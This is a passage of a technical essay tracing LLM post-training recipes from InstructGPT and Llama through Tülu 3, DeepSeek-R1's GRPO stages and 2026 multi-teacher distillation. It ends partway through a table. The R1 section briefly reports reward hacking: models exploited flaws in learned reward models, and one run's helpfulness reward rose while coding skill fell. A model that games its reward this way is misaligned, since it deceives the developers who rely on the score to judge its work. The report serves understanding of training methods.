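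The new stage, RLVR, had a small effect on average scores. The model with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR, and the model with 70 billion averaged 72.6, 76.2 and 76.2. RLVR had a larger effect on the tasks it targeted, at least in the largest model, whose score on a set of competition problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO and then rose to 67.3 after RLVR.

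### Applying the first three tests

| Part of the recipe | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2, 2023 | Llama 3, 2024 | Tülu 3, 2024 | Did it stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Yes |
| Example answers | None | 27,540 by people, plus public data | Mostly by models | 939,344 prompts, many answered by models | The stage did from 2023; its authors changed |
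| Comparisons | About 162,000, by people | 1.4 million by people, plus public data | By people; Meta gave no total | 354,192, mostly by GPT-4o | Yes, but the judge changed |
| Job of the reward model | Scores answers for PPO | Selects answers, later also scores them for PPO | Selects answers | Provides the starting weights for a helper network in RLVR | No |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | In PPO | In PPO | In DPO | In DPO and RLVR | Yes |
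| Last step | PPO | PPO | DPO | RLVR | No |
| Repetition | Weekly for about five weeks | Five versions | Six rounds | One pass | No |

The first test is whether developers took as given the operational principle that pretraining supplies the skills and training on judgements steers them. Anthropic's experiments support this. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small changes to the model would produce this pattern, because reward then grows with the size of the change and KL divergence with its square. They noted that the result looked much like sampling many answers from the starting model and keeping the best. Meta did this in its rejection sampling, which was enough for four versions of Llama 2.

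Mathematics and code fit the principle less well. When Ai2 left the mathematics examples out of the SFT stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems fell from 31.5 to 23.5, so the examples supplied part of that skill, though the model kept most of its score without them. Meta trained a code specialist on another trillion tokens, but that was more pretraining, and the model then went through the ordinary post-training stages. The recipes pass the first test, but more clearly for conversation than for problems with a right answer.

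The order of stages passes the second test, though only over a short period. From 2023, all three recipes began with pretraining, then used example answers, then preferences. Developers gave reasons when they departed from an earlier recipe. Meta explained why it dropped PPO and the extra loss term, but often described other steps only as "following Llama 2". Lambert and colleagues called InstructGPT's recipe "standard" and presented RLVR, which they added as the final stage, as new. Researchers outside these companies also wrote as if the arrangement needed no defence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), for instance, calls it "typical" to train a reward model first and then optimise against it. However, Anthropic's early recipe does not fit the sequence, and only sixteen months separate Llama 2 from Tülu 3. Developers also had not agreed on how to use preferences to improve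 a model.

The third test is the easiest to pass. Nearly everything in the table's changing rows aimed to improve the results of the same steps, through better examples, cheaper judges, more recent comparisons or a simpler algorithm. Much of the work consisted of even smaller adjustments. Meta, for example, found that synthetic long documents should make up 0.1 per cent of Llama 3's fine-tuning data. RLVR is the only addition that might count as a new kind of part.

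### How the practice spread

Developers shared their work most directly by releasing data. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons and hoped that such releases would become standard practice. *Llama 2* lists Anthropic's data among seven public collections, which together made up about half of the comparisons available to Meta. Meta used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data to train its safety reward model.

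Licences limited this kind of sharing. Ai2 chose not to use *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open preference dataset, because some of its prompts came from conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training. The outputs of finished models were a less visible route for sharing. When GPT-4o wrote answers and judged pairs for Tülu 3, some of what OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o presumably passed to Ai2's models, whatever recipe OpenAI had used.

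Developers also shared software and complete recipes. Ai2 released Tülu 3's model weights, data, training code and evaluation tools. For Tülu 3, it had relied on an open library, vLLM, to generate answers quickly, and had copied many small settings for PPO from earlier publications.

A month after Tülu 3, Ai2 published OLMo 2, a model that it had also pretrained. When asked in the Interconnects interview what the step from one to the other had involved, Lambert said, "We just applied the recipe." His textbook adds that the recipe also worked on SmolLM, a family of small models, and cites a paper by S. Alrashed on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Adjusting two settings inside someone else's recipe is a clear example of normal design. OLMo 2 is weaker evidence of agreement between developers, since the same institute made both it and Tülu 3. *Constitutional AI* is weaker evidence for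 the same reason, since Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reused the company's 2022 process for the helpful models.

Teaching turned some recipes into standard examples. Lambert's textbook has a section on "canonical" recipes, beginning with InstructGPT and Tülu 3, and in 2026 he was preparing a course on post-training. Such summaries can make the early recipes look neater and more alike than they were. The textbook lists about a million preference pairs and 10,000 RLVR prompts for Tülu 3, but the paper reports 354,192 and 29,946. Lambert's notes for Interconnects describe Llama 2 as using rejection sampling and PPO in each round, but Meta used no PPO in most rounds.

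People can also carry a practice from one employer to another, but the evidence for that here is slight. Lambert recruited Timbers to Ai2, and by the time of the interview Lambert had left and Timbers was leaving. Lambert was also involved in the Tülu 3 recipe, the textbook, the course and the interview, so these four sources are not independent evidence of agreement.

The larger gap is that the most capable models of the time are missing. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Lambert later said that Ai2 kept to three training stages partly because it could not expand its organisation as Meta could. The simplest recipe may therefore have spread because small teams could run it. That is a reason for convergence, but it gives little evidence of what the largest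 companies did.

### Ten recipes for image generators

In the neighbouring field of image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026. Most image generators make a picture by removing noise step by step, which is very different from predicting the next word. Yet all ten reports shared the same four stages: pretraining, continued training on a smaller and cleaner collection, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, under which the paper includes DPO. Wu and colleagues concluded that a laboratory entering the field no longer has to discover a recipe and only has to carry out the common one well.

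The count depends partly on interpretation, because only eight of the ten reports name the continued-training stage. For the other two, on Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0, Wu and colleagues counted late parts of pretraining that served the same purpose. The ten reports also cover only eight model families, and Wu and colleagues could only speculate about the leading closed systems.

A survey of this kind can show that developers who publish describe their work in the same few steps, but not whether they tried other orders, whether the common order is the best, or what companies that don't publish their methods do. It is evidence about language models only by analogy, though it does suggest that the same arrangement can be used even when the base model is completely different. *Video Generation Models* (2026) also found sequences of stages in video generation, but these include a step that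 compresses the model for release, so they match only partly.

Developers agreed on the stages of training but varied the methods within them. Wu and colleagues counted at least seven variants in a single year of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt. Car makers were in a similar position in 1915, before the V-8 engine prevailed.

### Do shared names hide different methods?

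One could object that developers used the same names for different methods. In InstructGPT, "supervised fine-tuning" meant imitating answers that contractors wrote, while in Llama 3 it mostly meant imitating answers that a model wrote and a reward model selected. Meta acknowledged the change but kept the name.

Similar methods can also have different names. *Llama 2* classes rejection sampling as one of two reinforcement learning algorithms. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts nearly the same operation under supervised fine-tuning, and according to Lambert's notes, Llama 3 used no online reinforcement learning. Meta's main change between the two models was to replace a late PPO step with DPO, but someone who compared only the labels would conclude that it had abandoned reinforcement learning.

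The objection is right about the labels. The usual reply is that a normal design allows its parts to vary, but any difference could be excused this way unless we can tell a variant of a part from a different part. In a process, we can do that by comparing what each step receives and what it passes on. Rejection sampling, PPO and DPO all take a model and human or AI preferences, either as pairs or as a reward model trained on them, and all return a model that gives the preferred kind of answer more often.

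Developers could also exchange these methods without rebuilding the rest of the process. *HelpSteer2* describes using one reward model with PPO, a repeated form of DPO, and SteerLM, a supervised method. Ai2's trials of PPO and DPO used the same prompts and produced similar scores. The change in who wrote the example answers is harder to reconcile with a shared design, because imitating answers that a reward model selected brings preferences into a stage that used to have none. But the stage still turned a base model into one that could hold a conversation.

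RLVR does not pass this check, because it rewards the model for reaching known answers or meeting checkable conditions, not for matching anyone's preferences. In Tülu 3 it was a new kind of training step in an otherwise familiar recipe, and the 70-billion-parameter model would have had the same average score without it.

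## Did reasoning-focused reinforcement learning replace the operating principle?

In September 2024, two months before Tülu 3 appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, a later version of o1 solved 79.2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, attributes such gains to longer reasoning before answering and to large-scale reinforcement learning, especially with rewards that a program can verify.

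OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook, considers the *DeepSeek-R1* report the clearest account of how to train a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the report in January 2025 and later published it in *Nature*.

### R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek first ran an experiment, R1-Zero, that skipped supervised fine-tuning. It suspected that human example answers would limit the model, because they often leave out where a solver doubts or checks a step. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The only guidance was a short template with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.

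A program scored each attempt. It compared mathematical answers with known ones, ran code against test cases, and gave a separate reward for using the tags. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also used no learned reward model for reasoning because it had seen models exploit the flaws of such reward models during long training.

Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 attempts per question. The share of AIME problems solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The count of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, though longer answers have more room for them. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000.

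R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. Within post-training, it looks like what Vincenti called radical design, because DeepSeek left out a stage that others took for granted and the model still worked well enough to justify further development.

### The four stages of R1

To build a usable model, DeepSeek restored the missing stages in a new order. The first stage, called a "cold start", was SFT on a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero generated the original solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.

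DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, as in R1-Zero but with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward lowered performance slightly, which DeepSeek accepted because people found the text easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than the model that had written the reasoning, on all 804,745 examples. The earlier reinforcement learning therefore influenced the final model only through text for it to imitate.

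The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Programs again checked the answers to reasoning questions. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests and used learned reward models to score the answers. The helpfulness reward model had been trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant. The safety reward model had been trained on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek kept this part short because more of it led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

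The table shows the model's scores at each of these stages. Codeforces ratings come from programming contests, IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests. Newer models have long since passed all these scores.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
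|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on 804,745 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checked answers and preferences | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The model gained most of its mathematical skill before the last stage of training, but its AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points during that stage. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, had scored 39.2 on AIME, 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 86.1 on IFEval. Compared with that model, the new recipe doubled the AIME score but made the model slightly worse at following formatting instructions.

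### How GRPO learns from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In PPO, the network that estimates what score to expect is usually about as large as the model in training, and its task is hard when a model writes thousands of tokens and may overturn its own earlier steps. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average as the expected score. The advantage of an answer measures how much better it did than the group:

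advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

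Training then adjusts the model to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min[ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage] − β × KL

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With an ε of 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further. The last term is the KL penalty.

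If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such questions during training. Rare successes count heavily, since a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in the usual form of the algorithm. It divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. It also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 100. Training therefore does little to keep wrong answers short, and this may explain some of the growth in length that DeepSeek took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

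In November 2025, *Escaping the Verifier* called GRPO the dominant algorithm for RLVR. GRPO's success is not by itself evidence of a new principle. It estimates the expected score with less compute, and PPO performed almost as well when DeepSeek tuned it carefully on a set of mathematics problems.

### Why many developers dropped the KL penalty

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty, with β at 0.001, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's run. A penalty with a moving reference can slow how fast the model changes, but it does not keep the model close to its starting point.

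Even with a fixed reference, a β of 0.001 would hardly limit where training could end. One extra point of reward would multiply an answer's weight in the formula for the optimum by exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the exact factor, but the conclusion still holds.

Many developers go further and omit the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a rule-based checker removes the main reason for it, and that omitting it saves the memory and computing the reference model would need. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), DAPO dropped the penalty because a model can acceptably move far from its starting point while learning to reason. By 2026, papers hardly needed to defend the omission. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO as its main baseline, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) mentions in half a sentence that it leaves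 the penalty out.

Not everyone agrees that the KL penalty should be removed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model trained without it may drift into incoherent text. NVIDIA kept the penalty, with a β of 0.0001 and occasional resets of the reference model, because this made training more stable and the answers more varied. It suggested that the case for removal applies mainly to base models, whereas its own run started from a small model already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that adding a penalty with a β of 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. The penalty had become a setting to tune, and its effects varied between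 runs.

### Supervised fine-tuning as preparation

The purpose of supervised fine-tuning also changed. In InstructGPT, it produced a working assistant that reinforcement learning then improved. R1's cold-start fine-tuning produced a model whose reasoning was readable but worse than R1-Zero's, and DeepSeek relied on the reinforcement learning that followed to raise its scores.

Under GRPO, a question gives no signal until the model answers it correctly at least once, so a round of imitation beforehand can help by making the first successes possible. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled test using chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements when the fine-tuning data included chains of two parts, but none when the data had no chains, even though the model could already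 solve the separate parts.

### A new principle or a new grader?

R1-Zero met neither half of the narrow statement of the principle, since it had no learned preferences and only a loose, moving anchor to its starting point. DeepSeek also expected models trained this way to surpass people at tasks a program can check, because human examples and opinions would no longer limit them. That expectation would make little sense for RLHF. On this reading, reasoning models work on a new principle.

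The opposite reading is that developers still take a pretrained model and reinforce the outputs that a grader scores highly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses most post-training as the same objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. This includes even imitation, because training on an example answer has the same effect as reinforcement learning in which the example gets a reward of 1 divided by its current probability and every other answer gets nothing. The mathematics is sound, but the formula is too general to settle whether two methods share a principle.

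R1 itself is better evidence for continuity. Much of its behavior in ordinary conversation comes from a final training stage that included learned preferences, and even in the reasoning stage, DeepSeek gave up some performance for text that people prefer to read. The small KL penalty is also weaker evidence of a break than it seems, because Anthropic's 2022 recipe used the same coefficient, β, with a preference model, though its rewards were on a different scale.

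Replacing learned preferences with a checker is harder to explain away, but it does not by itself fail the first of the five tests. The result depends on whether the training steers existing skills or supplies new ones, and researchers have debated almost the same question since early 2025.

### Does the training add abilities?

Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They started from base models, except in the code and image tests, where the models had already had some fine-tuning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter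 base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems one time in ten, and after training it solves one of them nine times in ten and never solves the other. Its average accuracy rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But in 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

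A model may guess a numerical answer correctly if it gets enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and concludes that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked few problems by hand, but their counts make luck an unlikely explanation for the base models' success. The results on code also support this, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

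Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks, and reported average gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they are in success at the first attempt, and Yue and colleagues never disputed that training improves this.

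Problems made up of smaller problems provide better evidence of new abilities. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it solves the problem about 60 per cent of the time. The model has only improved at steps it could already do, but it now usually solves a problem it rarely solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new capabilities in much this way, by improving the model at sub-tasks it can already solve until it can combine them into solutions the base model lacked.

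Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with structures they had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of existing problems joined together, then testing on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent for one with 30 billion. These results are strong evidence that practice in combining skills carries over to longer combinations. They don't show that reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills, and the algebra experiment in *Select and Improve*,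 where chains had to appear in the fine-tuning data first, suggests that sometimes it can't. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired answers often enough.

Researchers who looked inside the models mostly found modest changes. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's weights change almost in a straight line during training, and takes this as a sign that the algorithms amplify solutions that were dominant from early on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) counts 13 internal features that seem to appear only during training, and presents them as new reasoning capabilities. Some respond to phrases such as "The final answer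 is" and "we can write", and so look more like habits of presentation than new mathematics, although another responds to headings that break a problem into parts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that the training changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The format of a prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting point for reinforcement learning experiments on reasoning, averaged 38.2 per cent on five benchmarks when given the bare question and 0.0 per cent when given R1-Zero's template. If a training run starts from the template, part of a large gain may therefore be the recovery of abilities the model already had. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha" and "wait" in its solutions before any reinforcement learning.

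*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the most direct experiment. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", whereas the base model's openings varied widely. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", without further training, recovered 35 per cent of the gain, or about 3.3 points. Replacing a few later tokens with the trained model's tokens added another 5.2 points, for a total of about 8.5 of the 9.3. With these changes, the base model also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did. The experimenters needed the trained model to identify which tokens to change, so reinforcement learning had contributed something useful, but the base model could do most of the reasoning once those tokens were changed.

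The dispute is partly about what counts as an "ability". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a base model would find any solution if given unlimited attempts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, ask instead whether training makes a model reliably produce a useful behaviour. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in two, a user who gets one answer and cannot check it has good reason to call that a new ability. The operational principle, however, concerns where the solution came from. For single problems in mathematics and code, the evidence favours pretraining, while for long chains of steps the evidence is more evenly balanced. Almost all of this evidence comes from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders cannot run the same comparison on o1 because OpenAI has not released its base model.

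The clearest case of post-training adding skill involves imitation. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. By the first test, copying a stronger model's reasoning departs further from steering than RLVR does.

R1 departed further from the earlier recipes in how it arranged the training stages. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning before the main round of supervised fine-tuning, returned to the base model halfway through, and used learned preferences only in the last 400 steps. Lambert lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, both from 2025, as mirroring R1's recipe.

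## Do the recipes of 2026 share one arrangement?

DeepSeek itself soon changed R1's sequence of stages, according to Lambert's notes for Interconnects. In August 2025 the company combined its reasoning model and its ordinary assistant in one model. For V3.2, released that December, it trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a general model on their output, and finished with one GRPO run on all kinds of task.

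In 2026 DeepSeek and several other developers kept the specialists but began combining them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it generates.

The developers who publish these recipes are slightly behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, puts DeepSeek's April model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and the recipes for those closed models remain unknown.

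### Why developers turned to specialists

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, introduced MOPD in January 2026. The main reason, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), was a "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes others worse. A mild case had already occurred in Tülu 3, where DPO lowered the largest model's score on competition mathematics.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem at NVIDIA, where each kind of task added to the mixed reinforcement learning left a smaller share of the training signal for the others. The training covered about 15 kinds of task, from terminal commands to safety. Each batch held 8,192 attempts, 16 for each of 512 prompts. An equal split would have given each kind of task about 34 prompts.

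Lambert adds an organisational reason. Developers understand how to train a model on a single domain, and a company can give each domain to a different team. A single mixed run is much harder to divide among teams.

Training a model in one skill doesn't always weaken another. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reports steady gains in mathematics, science, code and tool-assisted reasoning from training on all four together. These subjects have a lot in common, though, and their answers are fairly easy to check. Zhipu was more worried about training for different goals one after another, because each new stage can weaken what the model learned earlier.

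### How the merging works

The developer first uses SFT to produce a general model, as in earlier recipes. Teams then train specialists from this model or the base model, giving each its own example answers and rewards. A coding specialist, for example, is trained to fix faults in real software and is rewarded when the repaired program passes hidden tests. The general model, sometimes after its own round of reinforcement learning, becomes the student.

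In the merging stage, the student receives a prompt, such as a geometry problem, and writes an answer. The training software passes that answer to the mathematics specialist, which only computes, at each position in the text, the probability it would have given the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. For a programming prompt, the coding specialist does this instead.

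*DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity to minimise as

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist number i, and wᵢ is a weight that reflects how important the specialist is. This is the same KL divergence as in the RLHF penalty. Engineers call it the reverse KL here because it averages over the tokens that the student would choose, whereas the forward KL averages over the teacher's choices.

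Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With one specialist and a weight of 1, the loss is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

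Although the formula sums over all the specialists, DeepSeek aims to have the student learn from the one relevant to the task, and the other developers send each prompt to a single teacher. Training would work badly if every specialist scored every answer. If a second specialist gave the two tokens the reverse probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, and both specialists had equal weight, the best the student could do would be to stay at 0.5 and 0.5, which matches neither.

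The full loss takes a lot of computation because a real model has more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position. Xiaomi, Zhipu and NVIDIA estimate it from only the token the student generated. They use log(teacher's probability / student's probability) for that token in place of the advantage in reinforcement learning. In the example, the first token would get +0.59 and the second −1.61. The student generates each half the time, so the average is −0.51, the negative of the loss.

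A single token's value can be far from that average. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek computes the loss over the whole vocabulary. To save memory, it stores each specialist's last internal state and reconstructs the probabilities from it when needed.

NVIDIA, by contrast, found in preliminary trials that matching the teacher's probabilities for many tokens never helped, and did consistently worse on some tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable when the student has written something the teacher never would have. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report from November, describes a third choice, the forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, with all the others grouped together. In the two-token example, the forward KL is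 0.37.

All these versions give the student feedback on every token, whereas RLVR usually gives one score for a whole attempt. They also don't require comparing a group of attempts. Zhipu reduced the group from 32 attempts per prompt to one, and NVIDIA found no benefit from using more than one.

Many developers of reasoning models had dropped the KL term from the RLHF objective and kept the reward. In its pure form, MOPD instead drops the reward and keeps the KL term, but a specialist replaces the reference model, so the term now pulls the student away from its starting point. Xiaomi's version also includes ordinary rewards by default.

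### Nine recipes side by side

Secondary accounts disagree about which models use on-policy distillation. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert grouped GLM-5 with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as simpler recipes without it. His notes list four stages for GLM-5: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general quality. But the paper *GLM-5* describes a fifth and final stage, "on-policy cross-stage distillation", with almost the same formula as Xiaomi's.

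Zhipu's GLM-5 uses on-policy distillation from several teachers, but not to merge specialists trained in parallel. Its teachers are versions of the model from earlier training stages, and the student learns from them to recover what later training had eroded.

Lambert's notes also cover Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026. Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on the reasoning they generated, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Lambert considers this recipe closer to R1 than to DeepSeek-V4. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the two smaller models that NVIDIA released in October, after Ultra. The table leaves out steps that only make a model faster or cheaper to run.

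| Model, 2026 | Stages after pretraining | Specialists | Method of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January | SFT on text; reinforcement learning on text and images | None in Lambert's notes | None |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, January | SFT; specialist training; MOPD | About six | MOPD, with ordinary rewards added |
| GLM-5, February | SFT; reinforcement learning for reasoning, agents and general quality; distillation | None; earlier versions act as teachers | On-policy distillation |
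| DeepSeek-V4, April | Specialist SFT and reinforcement learning; MOPD | More than ten | MOPD over the whole vocabulary |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | SFT; RLVR; two rounds of specialist training and MOPD | More than ten | MOPD on the student's own tokens |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June | Specialist reinforcement learning; SFT; reinforcement learning | Three | SFT on the specialists' reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October | SFT; RLVR with RLHF; specialist training; MOPD in two stages | Six | MOPD on the student's own tokens |
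| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, October | SFT; RLVR | None | None |
| Micius-Flash, November | SFT; MOPD | Four | MOPD on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens |

All but one of these recipes begin with SFT, and five of the nine end with MOPD. A sixth, GLM-5's, ends with a closely related method. The recipes differ much more in the number of specialists, the loss, and what happens between the first stage and the last.

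DPO finished each round of Llama 3's training, but Timbers observed that nearly every leading developer has since dropped it. Ai2, which used it for OLMo 3, is an exception. Lambert guesses that DPO is most useful for smoothing out a model that has imitated other developers' models, and that a developer whose examples come from its own models has less to smooth out.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3.5 Super a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and SFT, with 65.4 billion tokens drawn mostly from software repositories, proposed code changes and similar material. A tenth of the tokens came from records of agents at work, which resemble SFT data. MAI-Thinking-1 and OLMo 3 also had a mid-training stage. Mid-training still teaches the model to predict text, so it fits the old principle, but it prepares the model for particular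 kinds of post-training.

### How much of the specialists' skill reaches the student?

Xiaomi compared its student after MOPD with the best available teacher on 12 tests. The student scored higher on eight and lower on four. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* concludes that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains, but that overstates the results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the student's score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the teacher scored 51.7. The student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. On five of the tests, the "best teacher" was the student itself before MOPD, so there was no specialist skill to transfer.

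NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra are more informative because they show what share of the gap with each teacher the student closed over two rounds. A share above 100 per cent means the student overtook its teacher.

| Test | Student before MOPD | Teacher | Student after MOPD | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
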